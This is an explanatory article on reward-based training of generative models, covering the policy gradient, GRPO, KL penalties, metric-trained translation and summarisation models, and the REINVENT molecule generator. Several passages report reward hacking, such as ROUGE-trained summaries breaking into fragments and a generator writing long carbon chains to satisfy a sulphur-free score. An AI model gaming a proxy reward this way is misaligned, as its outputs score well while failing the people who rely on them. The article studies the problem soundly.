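# Reward signals for generative models, and what supervised losses cannot express

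## How generative models are trained and what a reward adds

A generative model, or generator, is a program, usually a large neural network, that produces text, images, molecules or other outputs by sampling. It assigns a probability to every possible output and draws one at random according to those probabilities. Most generators learn by imitation. Engineers collect examples of what they want, such as web pages, photographs or known drugs, and adjust the network's parameters until it gives those examples a high probability. This is called supervised learning, and the quantity this adjustment reduces is called a supervised loss.

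Reinforcement learning replaces the examples with a score. The generator produces an output, a program or a person or another neural network rates it, and training makes highly rated outputs more probable. Researchers call the rating a reward and the generator a policy. The main advantage is that nobody has to supply an output that would earn a high rating. Text generators trained on translation and summary scores appeared around 2015, and the method has since become routine. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) names three kinds of training that follow a language model's initial training, two of which use rewards.

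### Maximum likelihood

A language model writes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes the probability of each next token given the tokens so far, and the probability of a whole text x is the product of these. In logarithms the product becomes a sum:

log p(x) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Suppose a training sentence has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The sentence then has probability 0.01, and the logarithms of the three probabilities add up to about −4.6. Maximum likelihood training chooses the parameters that maximize this sum over all the training texts. Diffusion models, the common kind of image generator, have a related loss. Engineers add random noise to a training picture, the network predicts the noise, and the loss is the squared error of that prediction.

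A supervised next-token loss needs target outputs, because each of its terms is the log-probability of a token that somebody supplied. For some tasks, nobody has target outputs to supply. *Reinforcement Learning for Generative AI* (Cao, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of drug design, where the aim is to find molecules that are not in the dataset. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) adds the examples of protein stability and how efficiently cells translate a strand of RNA. A biologist can measure or predict these quantities for a given sequence without knowing which sequence maximises them.

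Supervised training also needs an unbroken chain of derivatives from the loss back to the parameters, to find which direction to move each parameter to lower the loss. The log-probability of a fixed text has such a chain, but a score on text that the model has just sampled does not, because sampling a token is a discrete choice. If the probability of "cat" rises from 0.30 to 0.31, the sampled word either stays the same or changes to another word. Often the score itself has no useful derivative either, because it is a count of matching phrases or a pass or fail. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Generative AI* (a different survey with the same title), conclude that such scores cannot serve as supervised losses.

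People therefore train on a differentiable objective and hope that it tracks the qualities they care about. Liang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models*, call likelihood and reconstruction error surrogates for those qualities. They attribute inconsistent motion in videos and structural errors in objects to the mismatch between the two.

### Expected reward and the policy gradient

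With a reward, the quantity to maximise is the average score of the generator's own outputs:

J = Σ p(y) r(y)

The sum runs over all possible outputs y. Here p(y) is the probability that the generator produces y, and r(y) is the reward for it. Writing ∇ for the derivative with respect to the generator's parameters,

∇J = Σ r(y) ∇p(y)

= Σ p(y) r(y) ∇log p(y)

= the average of r(y) ∇log p(y) over outputs sampled from the generator

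The first line holds because r(y) does not depend on the parameters, which affect how likely y is to be sampled but not its score once it has been. This is the only step where a derivative of the reward could have appeared. The second line uses the identity ∇log p = ∇p / p. The third line matters in practice because it lets us estimate the gradient by averaging over a few dozen texts sampled from the model, when summing over every possible text would be infeasible.

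This is the policy gradient, which Williams published in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. The term ∇log p(y) is the same gradient that maximum likelihood uses, so a policy-gradient step is a supervised step on a text the model generated, multiplied by the score. The scorer can be anything that returns a number, because the training code uses nothing else from it.

A small batch of samples gives a noisy estimate of the average, and Lambert notes that the estimate gets noisier when most rewards are 0 and a few are 1. If no sample in the batch scores above zero, this simple version leaves the model unchanged.

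### Baselines and GRPO

The standard way to reduce noise is to subtract a number, called the baseline, from each reward. The resulting differences are called advantages. For example, a generator might sample four answers to a question, one right and three wrong, with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0. Under the plain formula, only the right answer affects the update. If the baseline is the group's mean, 0.25, the right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25, so the update pushes the right answer's probability up and the other three down. If the rewards were 101, 100, 100 and 100, the plain formula would push all four probabilities up almost equally hard, but the advantages would be the same.

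Subtracting a constant b leaves the average gradient alone, because

Σ p(y) b ∇log p(y) = b Σ ∇p(y) = b ∇(1) = 0

Probabilities always add up to 1, and the derivative of 1 is zero. Strictly, b must not depend on the sample it applies to, but the group mean includes that sample. Lambert shows that this changes only the scale of the advantages. Comparing each answer with the mean of the other three gives advantages of 1 and −1/3, which are the earlier figures multiplied by 4/3.

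*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training language models to solve mathematics problems, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method now associated with this approach. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question (64 in that work), subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the example, the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the advantages become roughly 1.73 and −0.58. GRPO takes most of its methods from an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which stops rewarding further change once an update has moved a token's probability too far in the desired direction. PPO gets its baseline from a second network, typically about as large as the generator, that learns to predict the reward. GRPO doesn't need that network, which saves a great deal of memory.

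As a side effect, the division gives more weight to questions that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves. If one answer in 64 is right, its advantage is about 7.9, but if half are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1. Some researchers drop the division for this reason, though Lambert points out that a lone success on a hard question may be what one wants the model to learn from. When all the answers in a group earn the same reward, their advantages are zero and the question contributes nothing. *RePO* (2025) attributes this problem to tasks that are too easy or too hard and to generators whose answers have become too similar.

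Basic GRPO also gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If a wrong answer contains a sound step, training makes that step less likely along with the mistake, and only many samples can distinguish the two.

### Two other ways to use a score

Reward-weighted training stays closer to imitation. Engineers sample outputs from the model, score them, and run ordinary supervised training on them, either giving high scorers more weight or discarding low scorers. In the four-answer example, filtering gives the answers weights of 1, 0, 0 and 0. Supervised training on a human-written answer would give that answer a weight of 1, and GRPO would give the three wrong answers negative weights. When the samples come from the current model and rewards are only 0 or 1, filtering produces the same gradient, up to scale, as the policy gradient without a baseline.

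Many methods that train on filtered samples draw those samples only once, from the original model. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) identifies this as the main difference from reinforcement learning, and treats a version that resamples over several rounds as a simple form of reinforcement learning. In *DeepSeekMath*, filtering answers from the current model worked clearly better than filtering answers from the starting model, but the gap appeared only late in training, once the two models had become more different.

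The remaining method, backpropagation through the reward, is less general than the policy gradient because it needs a reward with derivatives. Some rewards have them, notably those that are themselves neural networks. An image generator's outputs are also continuous, so a slight change in a parameter produces a slight change in the picture. Engineers can then compute derivatives from the score back through the picture and the denoising steps to the parameters. Clark and colleagues did this with a method called DRaFT, and argue that reinforcement learning ignores useful information in such cases. A policy gradient uses only each picture's score, whereas the derivative also gives the direction in which every pixel should change. In their test on a score for beauty, DRaFT was more than 200 times faster than the policy-gradient alternative.

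The need for a gradient from the reward back to the model is still a severe restriction. A file size or a unit test has no derivative, and sampling words blocks the gradient even when the reward is smooth. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) describes one way around the reward's missing derivative, which is to train a smooth network to imitate the reward and then differentiate that network. This adds another possible source of error in the score.

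### The KL penalty and the tilted distribution

When a generator is trained to maximize expected reward, the optimum is to produce its single best-scoring output every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) stress in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this is true even when the reward is flawless and exploration is good. Few people want a chatbot that always gives the same reply, however good that reply is. In practice, less extreme versions of the problem appear as repetitive, less fluent text.

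The usual cure is to charge the generator for moving away from where it started. Write p₀ for the reference model, normally the generator as it stood before reward training (chemists call it the prior). The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖p₀), is the average of log[p(y)/p₀(y)] over outputs sampled from p. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The new objective is

J = average of r(y) − β KL(p‖p₀)

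where β sets the price of departure. For text, the penalty splits neatly into one charge per token: β times the difference between the new and the old log-probability. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, the reward arrives once, at the end of the text, while the penalty accrues along the way.

This objective has an exact solution. Put both terms inside one average and take out −β:

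J = −β × average of log[ p(y) / (p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ]

The denominator is nearly a probability distribution, except that it does not add up to 1. Let Z be its sum over all outputs, and define p*(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Then

J = −β KL(p‖p*) + β log Z

Z does not depend on p, and a divergence is never negative, so J is largest when p equals p*. The tilted distribution p* is the reference probability of each output times exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

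A small case shows how it behaves. Let the reference model have three possible outputs, with rewards 0, 0 and 1.

| Output | Reward | Reference probability | Tilted, β = 0.5 | Tilted, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.08 |
| B | 0 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| C | 1 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.89 |

At β = 0.5 the factor for C is exp(2), about 7.4, and C rises from one output in twenty to more than one in four. At β = 0.2 the factor is exp(5), about 148, and C makes up most of the outputs. In both cases A stays 2.8 times as probable as B, because they have the same reward and are therefore multiplied by the same factor. This is how a reward can change which outputs a generator is likely to produce while its text stays fluent and varied.

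An output D with reference probability zero would stay at zero under any reward, since zero times anything is zero. Very small probabilities are nearly as much of a problem in practice. If the reference model produces some output once in a billion samples, then according to the formula, a reward of 1 with β below about 0.05 would make it the most common output. But a training run that draws a few million samples will probably never sample that output, and so will never reinforce it.

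Uehara and colleagues use the same formula for image and molecule generators. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) applies it to both human preferences and correctness checks, with only the source of r changing. The paper also pairs the penalised objective with reward-weighted training, which samples from the reference model, weights each sample by exp(r/β) and maximises likelihood. If that training runs to the end, the best possible generator is again p*.

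Korbak and colleagues read p* as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. On this reading, supervised training and penalised reward training both reduce a divergence between the model and a target distribution, but they measure it in opposite directions. Supervised training averages over samples from the target, so it requires those samples, while reward training averages over the generator's own samples and needs only a way to score them. Korbak and colleagues also argue that the method succeeds because of the penalty, not because it maximises reward. Later practice gives some reason to doubt so strong a claim, since Lambert reports that many teams training models to reason have removed the penalty entirely. Without the penalty, any mixture of top-scoring outputs is optimal, and the mixture a run produces depends on where training started and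 when it stopped.

### Where rewards come from, and reward hacking

The policy gradient accepts any number as a reward, so the practical question is who or what produces the number. Cao and colleagues sort the sources into four groups:

- Discriminators, which are networks that learn to tell real examples from generated ones. The reward is the probability that the discriminator gives to "real".
- Hand-written rules, which by their count cover most of the work. These include the standard test scores for translation and summaries, and home-made rules such as a penalty for dull replies in a dialogue.
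- Distribution discrepancy, a measure of how far apart two distributions lie. The KL penalty belongs here. So does a system that learned to ask clarifying questions about moral dilemmas, with a reward that grew with the gap between the moral judgments that different answers led to.
- Models trained on human labels. People rate or compare outputs, a network (the reward model) learns to predict their verdicts, and its predictions serve as the reward.

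Hardly any of these rewards measures exactly what the designers want. A translation score counts overlapping phrases, and a reward model predicts what a rater would have said. Each is a proxy reward, a number that stands in for the real aim and matches it only in part. Reward hacking means raising the proxy in ways that fail or damage the real aim. Franceschelli and Musolesi connect it to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. They conclude that a team that trains on its test score needs a new test.

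The term is applied loosely in borderline cases. Clark and colleagues use it for an image generator that ended up drawing nearly the same high-scoring picture every time, and they blame deficiencies in the reward. Korbak and colleagues' argument implies that unpenalised training would drift towards such repetition even with a perfect reward. Both can be right: if the designers wanted variety but the reward scored pictures one at a time, the proxy left out part of their aim.

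The tilted distribution shows why small errors in a reward matter so much. If the proxy reward r is an output's true value u plus an error e, the tilt exp(r/β) equals exp(u/β) times exp(e/β), so the error changes the output's probability as much as an equal amount of true value would. For example, if output C in the table above is worthless and the scorer gave it a reward of 1 by mistake, the optimally trained generator at β = 0.2 produces it almost nine times in ten, while the reference model produced it one time in twenty. By contrast, a wrong target in a supervised dataset of a million examples is only a millionth of the data.

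## Text generators trained on translation and summary scores

### Two gaps between training and use

In 2015 a typical neural translation model was trained on pairs of sentences. Given a German sentence and the first few words of a human's English translation, it had to predict the next English word. In use, the model has no human translation and must continue its own. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) called this mismatch exposure bias, because training exposes the model only to correct beginnings. After a mistake, the model has to continue a kind of text it was never trained on, which makes further mistakes more likely. A model that gets 2% of words wrong makes at least one mistake in about 40% of 25-word sentences.

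The other gap is that the training loss is computed one word at a time, while researchers judge the finished text. They usually use an automatic score, BLEU for translations or ROUGE for summaries, and neither has a usable derivative.

Scheduled sampling, which Ranzato and colleagues call Data as Demonstrator (DAD), was an earlier, partial fix for exposure bias. It replaces some of the correct words in the model's input with words the model has just predicted, but it leaves the targets unchanged, so they may no longer fit the input. Suppose the human translation is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk". The model has produced four words, so its next target is the fifth word of the human translation, which is "walk". Training then pushes it towards "I took a walk walk". The sentence was already acceptable, but a word-by-word loss cannot take that into account. Ordinary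 supervised training avoids this error only because it never shows the model its own words.

### BLEU and ROUGE

BLEU and ROUGE compare a candidate text with one or more references, which people wrote for the same input. BLEU calculates the share of the candidate's single words that also occur in the reference, and does the same for runs of two, three and four words. It takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the result if the candidate is shorter than the reference. *ROUGE* (2004) introduced a family of scores for summaries. ROUGE-1 counts shared words and ROUGE-2 counts shared word pairs. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

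If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the candidate is "I took a walk", all four of the candidate's words match, and so do two of its three word pairs ("I took" and "took a"). The geometric mean of 1 and 2/3 is 0.82. BLEU multiplies this by exp(1 − 5/4), or 0.78, because the candidate has four words and the reference has five, so the score on words and pairs is 0.64. ROUGE-2 recall is 0.50, because the candidate contains two of the reference's four word pairs. BLEU on runs of up to four words is zero, because the candidate's only four-word run does not match and one zero makes the geometric mean zero.

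| Candidate | BLEU, runs up to 2 | BLEU, runs up to 4 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I took a walk | 0.64 | 0 | 0.50 |
| I went for a long stroll | 0.32 | 0 | 0.25 |
| took a long walk I | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

The garbled candidate scores best in every column, and the good paraphrase scores worst or ties for worst. Researchers normally pool the counts over thousands of sentences before computing BLEU, which removes the zeros and averages out much of this noise. A reward has to be computed for each text separately, so it contains all of the noise.

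The supervised loss and the BLEU reward both rely on the same human translation. The reward adds a way to grade translations that differ from the human one, but no new information about the correct translation.

### MIXER

Ranzato and colleagues never got REINFORCE to converge from a random start, although the policy gradient can in principle train on BLEU from the first step. Their vocabularies had around 10,000 words and their sentences 10 to 30 positions, which gives between 10⁴⁰ and 10¹²⁰ possible texts. An untrained model picks roughly evenly from all of them, so nearly every sample is nonsense with a score near zero, and there are almost no good samples to reinforce. A model with ordinary supervised training behaves roughly as if it were choosing among 50 words at each position. That still leaves about 10¹⁷ ten-word headlines, but many of them are sensible.

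Their method, Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce (MIXER), therefore starts from a supervised model and hands the text over to the reward a few words at a time, beginning at the end:

1. Train with the supervised loss alone for 20 to 25 passes through the data.
2. Keep the supervised loss for all but the last Δ words of each text, where Δ is 2 or 3. The model reads the correct words up to that point and writes the last Δ itself. Score the whole text and apply REINFORCE to the words the model wrote.
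3. After five more passes, hand over the last 2Δ words, then 3Δ, until the model writes everything.

With Δ = 2, a headline of up to 15 words takes eight of these stages. In the first, the model samples words at only two positions and the rest of the text is correct, so some samples score well and others badly, and REINFORCE can learn from the difference. A small linear predictor supplies the baseline by estimating the reward from the model's internal state.

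The team tried this on three tasks with small recurrent networks, the standard text generators of the time. The summarisation model wrote headlines from the first sentence of a news article and was trained on about 179,000 pairs. The translation model turned German into English and was trained on 153,000 sentences of subtitles from TED talks. The captioning model described photographs and was trained on about 80,000 images with five human captions each. Besides MIXER and DAD, the team tested their own method, E2E, which feeds the model a weighted blend of its top predictions so that derivatives can flow through. The table gives ROUGE-2 for summarisation and BLEU for the other two, both multiplied by 100, as is usual.

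| Task | Supervised | E2E | DAD | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 13.01 | 12.78 | 12.18 | 16.22 |
| Translation | 17.74 | 17.77 | 20.12 | 20.73 |
| Captioning | 27.8 | 26.42 | 28.16 | 29.16 |

MIXER scored highest on all three tasks, but the reward's contribution varied. In translation, DAD achieved 2.4 points of MIXER's 3-point gain without a reward, so most of that gain may come from training the model on its own words. In summarisation, DAD lowered the score, and the whole gain depended on the reward.

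Translation programs usually use beam search, which builds several candidate texts at once and picks the most probable. On two of the three tasks, MIXER without beam search beat the other methods even when they used it, and it ran at least ten times faster than a supervised model that kept ten candidates.

In the summarisation task, the MIXER model trained on ROUGE scored three points higher on ROUGE than the supervised model but more than two points lower on BLEU, although both metrics count phrases that overlap with the same human headlines. On BLEU, the supervised model scored 8.16, the MIXER model trained on ROUGE scored 5.80, and the MIXER model trained on BLEU scored 9.32.

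### Self-critical training

MIXER needed a schedule and a separate predictor for its baseline. *Neural Abstractive Text Summarization with Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Shi, Keneshloo and colleagues, 2020) lists two later attempts to make training more stable. Actor-critic methods train a second network to estimate how well a partial text will turn out. *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016) introduces a simpler method. For each picture, the model writes one caption by sampling and another by taking the most probable word at every step, as it would in use. The second caption's score is the baseline. GRPO's group mean now serves much the same purpose.

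Rennie and colleagues trained on CIDEr, a caption score that gives more weight to phrases that are rare across captions. This raised one model's score from 90.9 to 106.3. A combination of four stronger models raised the public leaderboard record from 104.9 to 114.7. They also found that if they started from a supervised model, they could train the whole caption on the reward at once, without MIXER's gradual handover.

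They then trained the same network on each of four scores and measured it on all four:

| Trained on | CIDEr | ROUGE-L | BLEU | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised loss | 90.9 | 52.3 | 28.6 | 24.1 |
| CIDEr | 106.3 | 54.3 | 31.9 | 25.5 |
| ROUGE-L | 97.7 | 55.4 | 31.6 | 24.5 |
| BLEU | 94.4 | 53.9 | 33.2 | 24.6 |
| METEOR | 80.5 | 51.3 | 25.3 | 25.9 |

Each score was highest for the model trained on it. Training on CIDEr raised all four scores, which is decent evidence that the captions improved. Training on METEOR, which also credits synonyms, raised that score but lowered the other three below those of the supervised starting model, a decline that the METEOR results alone would not have shown.

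Some of the captions were better after reward training. For a photograph of a boat in an odd place, the best supervised models produced "a blue of a building with a blue umbrella on it", while the CIDEr-trained models described a blue boat sitting on the side of a building. The CIDEr-trained models were also more confident, giving the words in their caption an average probability of about 0.82, compared with 0.29 for the supervised models. But reward training also made a weaker network more confident, with an average of 0.69 compared with 0.37, even though it described the same photograph as a statue of a man on a bike.

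### Higher scores without better text

None of these results involved asking people which text they preferred, but Google did ask while building the neural system that was to replace the phrase-based one in Google Translate. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a supervised model trained to convergence on 36 million English–French sentence pairs, followed by about three days of reward training. BLEU works poorly on single sentences, so the team used a variant called GLEU. It counts all matching runs of one to four words together, divides that count separately by the number of such runs in the candidate and in the reference, and takes the smaller result. "I took a walk" has 7 matching runs out of its own 10 and the reference's 14, so its GLEU is 0.5, while its BLEU was zero. The baseline was the mean of 15 samples, and the team kept the supervised loss in the training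 objective with a small weight.

Averaged over eight models, BLEU for English to French rose from 38.95 to 39.92. For English to German, BLEU fell from 24.67 to 24.60, despite a gain on the development data. The team then combined the eight English-to-French models and had people fluent in both languages rate 500 sentences from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect).

| English to French | BLEU | Human rating |
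|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural, before reward training | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural, after reward training | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translators | – | 4.82 |

The paper offers three possible reasons why the ratings did not improve: 500 sentences is a small sample, 0.81 points of BLEU may be too little for people to notice, and BLEU may not match what people mean by quality. The table allows a crude check of the second reason. Moving from the phrase-based system to the neural one gained 3.35 points of BLEU and 0.59 in the ratings. At that rate, another 0.81 points would have raised the rating by about 0.14, but it fell by 0.02. A sample of 500 could perhaps hide a difference of that size, so the comparison is inconclusive by itself. Google found the result discouraging enough to leave reward training out of its experiments on production data.

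The evidence from summarisation is much harder to dismiss. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a model to summarise CNN and Daily Mail news articles in about 50 words. They used self-critical training with ROUGE-L as the reward and compared three versions: supervised loss only, reward only, and a weighted sum of the two. For 100 articles, five people rated each summary from 1 to 10.

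| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reward only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The reward-only model had the best ROUGE scores and by far the worst ratings. Its summaries tended to start well and then break into fragments. One, about a Formula 1 race, ends with "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." That summary scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, against 41.58 for the supervised model's summary of the same article. ROUGE-L allows gaps between matching words, so a fragment can earn credit for having words in the right order. When the team rewarded ROUGE-2 instead, the summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

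This is reward hacking in the sense of the previous section, and even a fairly mild reward produced it. The model had learned grammar during supervised training as a side effect of predicting human sentences. ROUGE does not directly measure grammar, so once the supervised loss was removed, nothing in training kept the model's output grammatical.

To remedy this, Paulus and colleagues added the supervised loss back to the reward objective. The mixed version kept a little over half of the ROUGE-1 gain, and human raters scored it slightly above the supervised model. On a second dataset, from the New York Times, it scored almost as high in ROUGE-1 as reward alone (47.03 against 47.22). Others adopted it quickly. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) used the mixed loss in all its reward experiments to keep the summaries readable, and *Fast Abstractive Summarization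 with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) left the reward-only scores out of its comparison because those summaries read so badly. The supervised term does roughly what the KL penalty does in later systems, but it needs a human-written text for every input, whereas the penalty needs only a copy of the model from before reward training.

Mixing in a supervised loss doesn't make the score a better measure of quality, though. Google's system used one, and its human ratings still didn't improve. By the time of the review *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), better networks and extra machine-translated training data had raised the supervised baseline so far that reward training added little.

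### Learned scores, and translation since 2025

Another response to a bad score is to learn a better one. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) rewarded its generator for texts that a discriminator classified as human-written. The discriminator can score only finished texts, so to grade a word in the middle, the program completes the text several times from that point and averages the scores. The two networks train in turns. If the generator trains too long between discriminator updates, the discriminator's scores become misleading.

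In a test of SeqGAN, seventy experts judged 60 classical Chinese quatrains. They took 54% of SeqGAN's poems for human work, compared with 42% of a supervised model's and 60% of the real ones. The discriminator was trained only on the same collection of poems and the generator's attempts, so its reward could measure a poem's resemblance to that collection but not its quality.

Translation researchers eventually moved to scores learned from people's ratings. The best known is COMET, a network that reads the source sentence, a candidate translation and a reference translation, then predicts the rating a human would give the candidate. According to *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026), COMET has consistently agreed with human judgments better than BLEU has, across many languages and subjects.

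Metric rewards are still in use, and many now come from relatives of COMET. The *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025), on a family of translation models from the Chinese company Tencent, describes GRPO training on the sum of a score from a large version of COMET, a grade from a general-purpose language model, and a measure of how many key terms match the reference. Late in training the models began to repeat themselves, so the team added a penalty for repetition.

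Overlap scores are also still in use. *Structured Document Translation via Format Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tried several of them as rewards for translating documents with XML markup. Training on BLEU did not improve COMET the most, which the paper attributes to "reward overfitting". A reward that compares the text of matching document parts character by character improved it more. The same pattern appears in Rennie and colleagues' table from nine years earlier. *GRRM* (2026) builds a reward model specifically for translation, and *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026) does without the human reference translations that BLEU requires.

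## Molecule generators trained on predicted chemical properties

Drug designers have no equivalent of the human translations that BLEU needs, but they often have a program that estimates some property of any molecule, such as how likely it is to bind to a given protein. In *Molecular De-Novo Design through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Olivecrona, Blaschke and colleagues (2017) trained a generator called REINVENT on such estimates. It was developed at the drug company AstraZeneca, which now uses it in most of its drug discovery programmes, according to *Generative Active Learning for Molecular Design with REINVENT* (Klähn, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026).

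### Molecules as text

REINVENT writes molecules in SMILES, a notation that represents a chemical structure as a string of characters. Letters stand for atoms, parentheses enclose branches, and matching digits mark the two atoms that bond to close a ring. Ethanol is CCO, with the hydrogen atoms omitted, and benzene is c1ccccc1. An ordinary language model can learn to write these strings one token at a time.

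The team trained a recurrent network, called the prior, by maximum likelihood on 1.5 million structures from ChEMBL, a public database of molecules and their biological activity. Of the strings the prior generated, 94% represented valid molecules, and 90% of those were not in the training data. The prior is trained to match ChEMBL as a whole, so it is not biased toward molecules that suit a particular project.

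### The augmented likelihood

Reward training starts from a copy of the prior, which the team calls the agent. A scoring function S gives every finished string a number between −1 and 1. For each string that the agent samples, the program computes a target, the augmented likelihood, and a loss:

log P(augmented) = log P(prior) + σS

loss = [log P(augmented) − log P(agent)]²

The constant σ sets how much the score counts. Suppose the prior gives a string a log-probability of −20 and σ is 2. With a score of 1, the target is −18, so the agent should write the string about 7.4 times as often as the prior does. With a score of −1, the target is −22, so the agent should write it about a seventh as often as the prior does.

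P(augmented) equals P(prior) × exp(σS), which is the tilted distribution with β = 1/σ, except that nothing divides it by Z. The targets therefore don't add up to 1, and the agent cannot match all of them. This turns out not to matter. The gradient of the loss on one sampled string is

−2 [log P(prior) + σS − log P(agent)] ∇log P(agent)

When the agent equals the tilted distribution, the bracketed term equals log Z for every string. The gradient then averages to zero, because a constant times ∇log P(agent) averages to zero, which is also why subtracting a baseline adds no bias. REINVENT's loss resembles supervised regression but has the same optimum as reward training with a KL penalty.

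### Avoiding sulphur

In the first test, the team trained the agent to write molecules without sulphur. The score S was 1 for a valid string with no sulphur, 0 for an invalid string, and −1 for a string with sulphur. They compared REINVENT's loss with three alternatives: a version that sets a target for each character instead of the whole string, REINFORCE with S as the reward, and REINFORCE with log P(prior) + σS as the reward. Each method trained for 1,000 steps from the same prior. The table gives averages over three runs, and its last four rows cover only the sulphur-free molecules.

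| | Prior | REINVENT | Per-character target | REINFORCE | REINFORCE + prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid strings | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Without sulphur | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Molecular weight | 371 | 367 | 372 | 585 | 232 |
| Greasiness (cLogP) | 3.36 | 3.37 | 3.39 | 11.3 | 3.05 |
| Rotatable bonds | 5.39 | 5.41 | 6.08 | 30.0 | 2.8 |
| Aromatic rings | 2.26 | 2.26 | 2.09 | 0.57 | 2.11 |

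REINFORCE and REINVENT produce the same share of molecules without sulphur, but REINFORCE does so by writing long chains of carbon. A string made only of the letter C is always valid and never contains sulphur, so it reliably scores 1. The scoring rule did not include resemblance to a drug. These molecules score 11.3 for greasiness, a logarithmic measure of how much a molecule prefers oil to water.

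Adding the prior's log-probability to the reward made long carbon chains score poorly, because the prior rarely generates them. The generator produced small, simple molecules instead. Every extra token lowers a string's log-probability, so short strings tend to score well. A full KL penalty also includes the generator's own log-probability, which lowers the score for producing the same few strings repeatedly. Without that term, the generator scores best by always producing the single string with the highest sum of reward and prior log-probability.

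The tilted distribution predicts REINVENT's result quite closely. With σ = 2, a sulphur-free molecule gains a factor of exp(4), about 55, over one with sulphur. Applying this factor to the prior's 66 to 34 split gives 99% without sulphur, and the agent reached 98%. All valid sulphur-free molecules gain the same factor and keep their relative frequencies, which is why their average weight and greasiness hardly changed. The formula also predicts about 99% valid strings, but the agent reached 95%, so it probably had not fully converged to the tilted distribution after 1,000 steps.

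### Molecules for the dopamine receptor

A more realistic test used the dopamine receptor D2, a protein that many antipsychotic drugs act on. The reward came from a classifier, which the team trained on 4,526 molecules known to be active against the receptor and a much larger number of inactive ones. They grouped similar actives before splitting the data, so that the 1,405 test actives would not be near copies of the training ones. On the test set, the classifier found 82% of the actives, and 97% of the molecules it flagged were active. The score was 2P − 1, where P is the classifier's estimated probability that the molecule is active.

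The team ran the experiment from two priors. One was trained on 1.5 million structures that included most of the known D2 actives. For the other, they removed every known D2 active from the training data. Both agents trained for 3,000 steps with σ = 7.

| | Full prior | Its agent | Prior without D2 actives | Its agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted active | 3% | 97% | 2% | 96% |
| Similar to a training active | 2% | 79% | 2% | 75% |
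| Test actives recovered | 1.4% | 12.6% | 0.3% | 7.3% |
| Samples that are test actives | 0.017% | 4.0% | 0.005% | 1.5% |

The 96% measures the same reward the model was trained on, like a ROUGE score for a model trained on ROUGE. Going from P = 0 to P = 1 multiplies a molecule's target probability by exp(14), or about 1.2 million, whether or not the classifier is right about it. The classifier's 97% precision applies to molecules that chemists had already made and measured, and may not hold for new molecules that training selected for their high scores. Olivecrona and colleagues acknowledge that the activity of the new compounds depends on the classifier's accuracy.

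The recovered test actives are much better evidence, because laboratories had measured these molecules and neither the classifier nor the reduced prior had trained on them. The agent generated about 100 of the 1,405 test actives, and the chance that any one sample was a test active rose 300-fold, to 1.5%. The reward therefore carried information about the receptor that the prior lacked. But the classifier predicted that 96% of the samples were active, and the experiment doesn't show how many of the remaining molecules would work.

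### Could supervised training have done this?

The generator could have learned to avoid sulphur without a reward. Judging by the prior's output, about a third of the ChEMBL molecules contain sulphur. Deleting them would leave about a million, and training on those by maximum likelihood should give nearly the same generator. This is because, with a yes-or-no score and a large σ, the tilted distribution is the prior restricted to the molecules that pass.

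Supervised training could also have steered the generator toward molecules active at the dopamine receptor. Olivecrona and colleagues cite an earlier generator that produced a high share of predicted actives after fine-tuning on known actives for a target. One could also sample a million molecules from the prior, keep the 2% that the classifier rates as active, and train on those. That would be reward-weighted training, and it would still need the classifier. The paper compares REINVENT only with other policy-gradient methods, so it does not establish how much worse either alternative would have performed.

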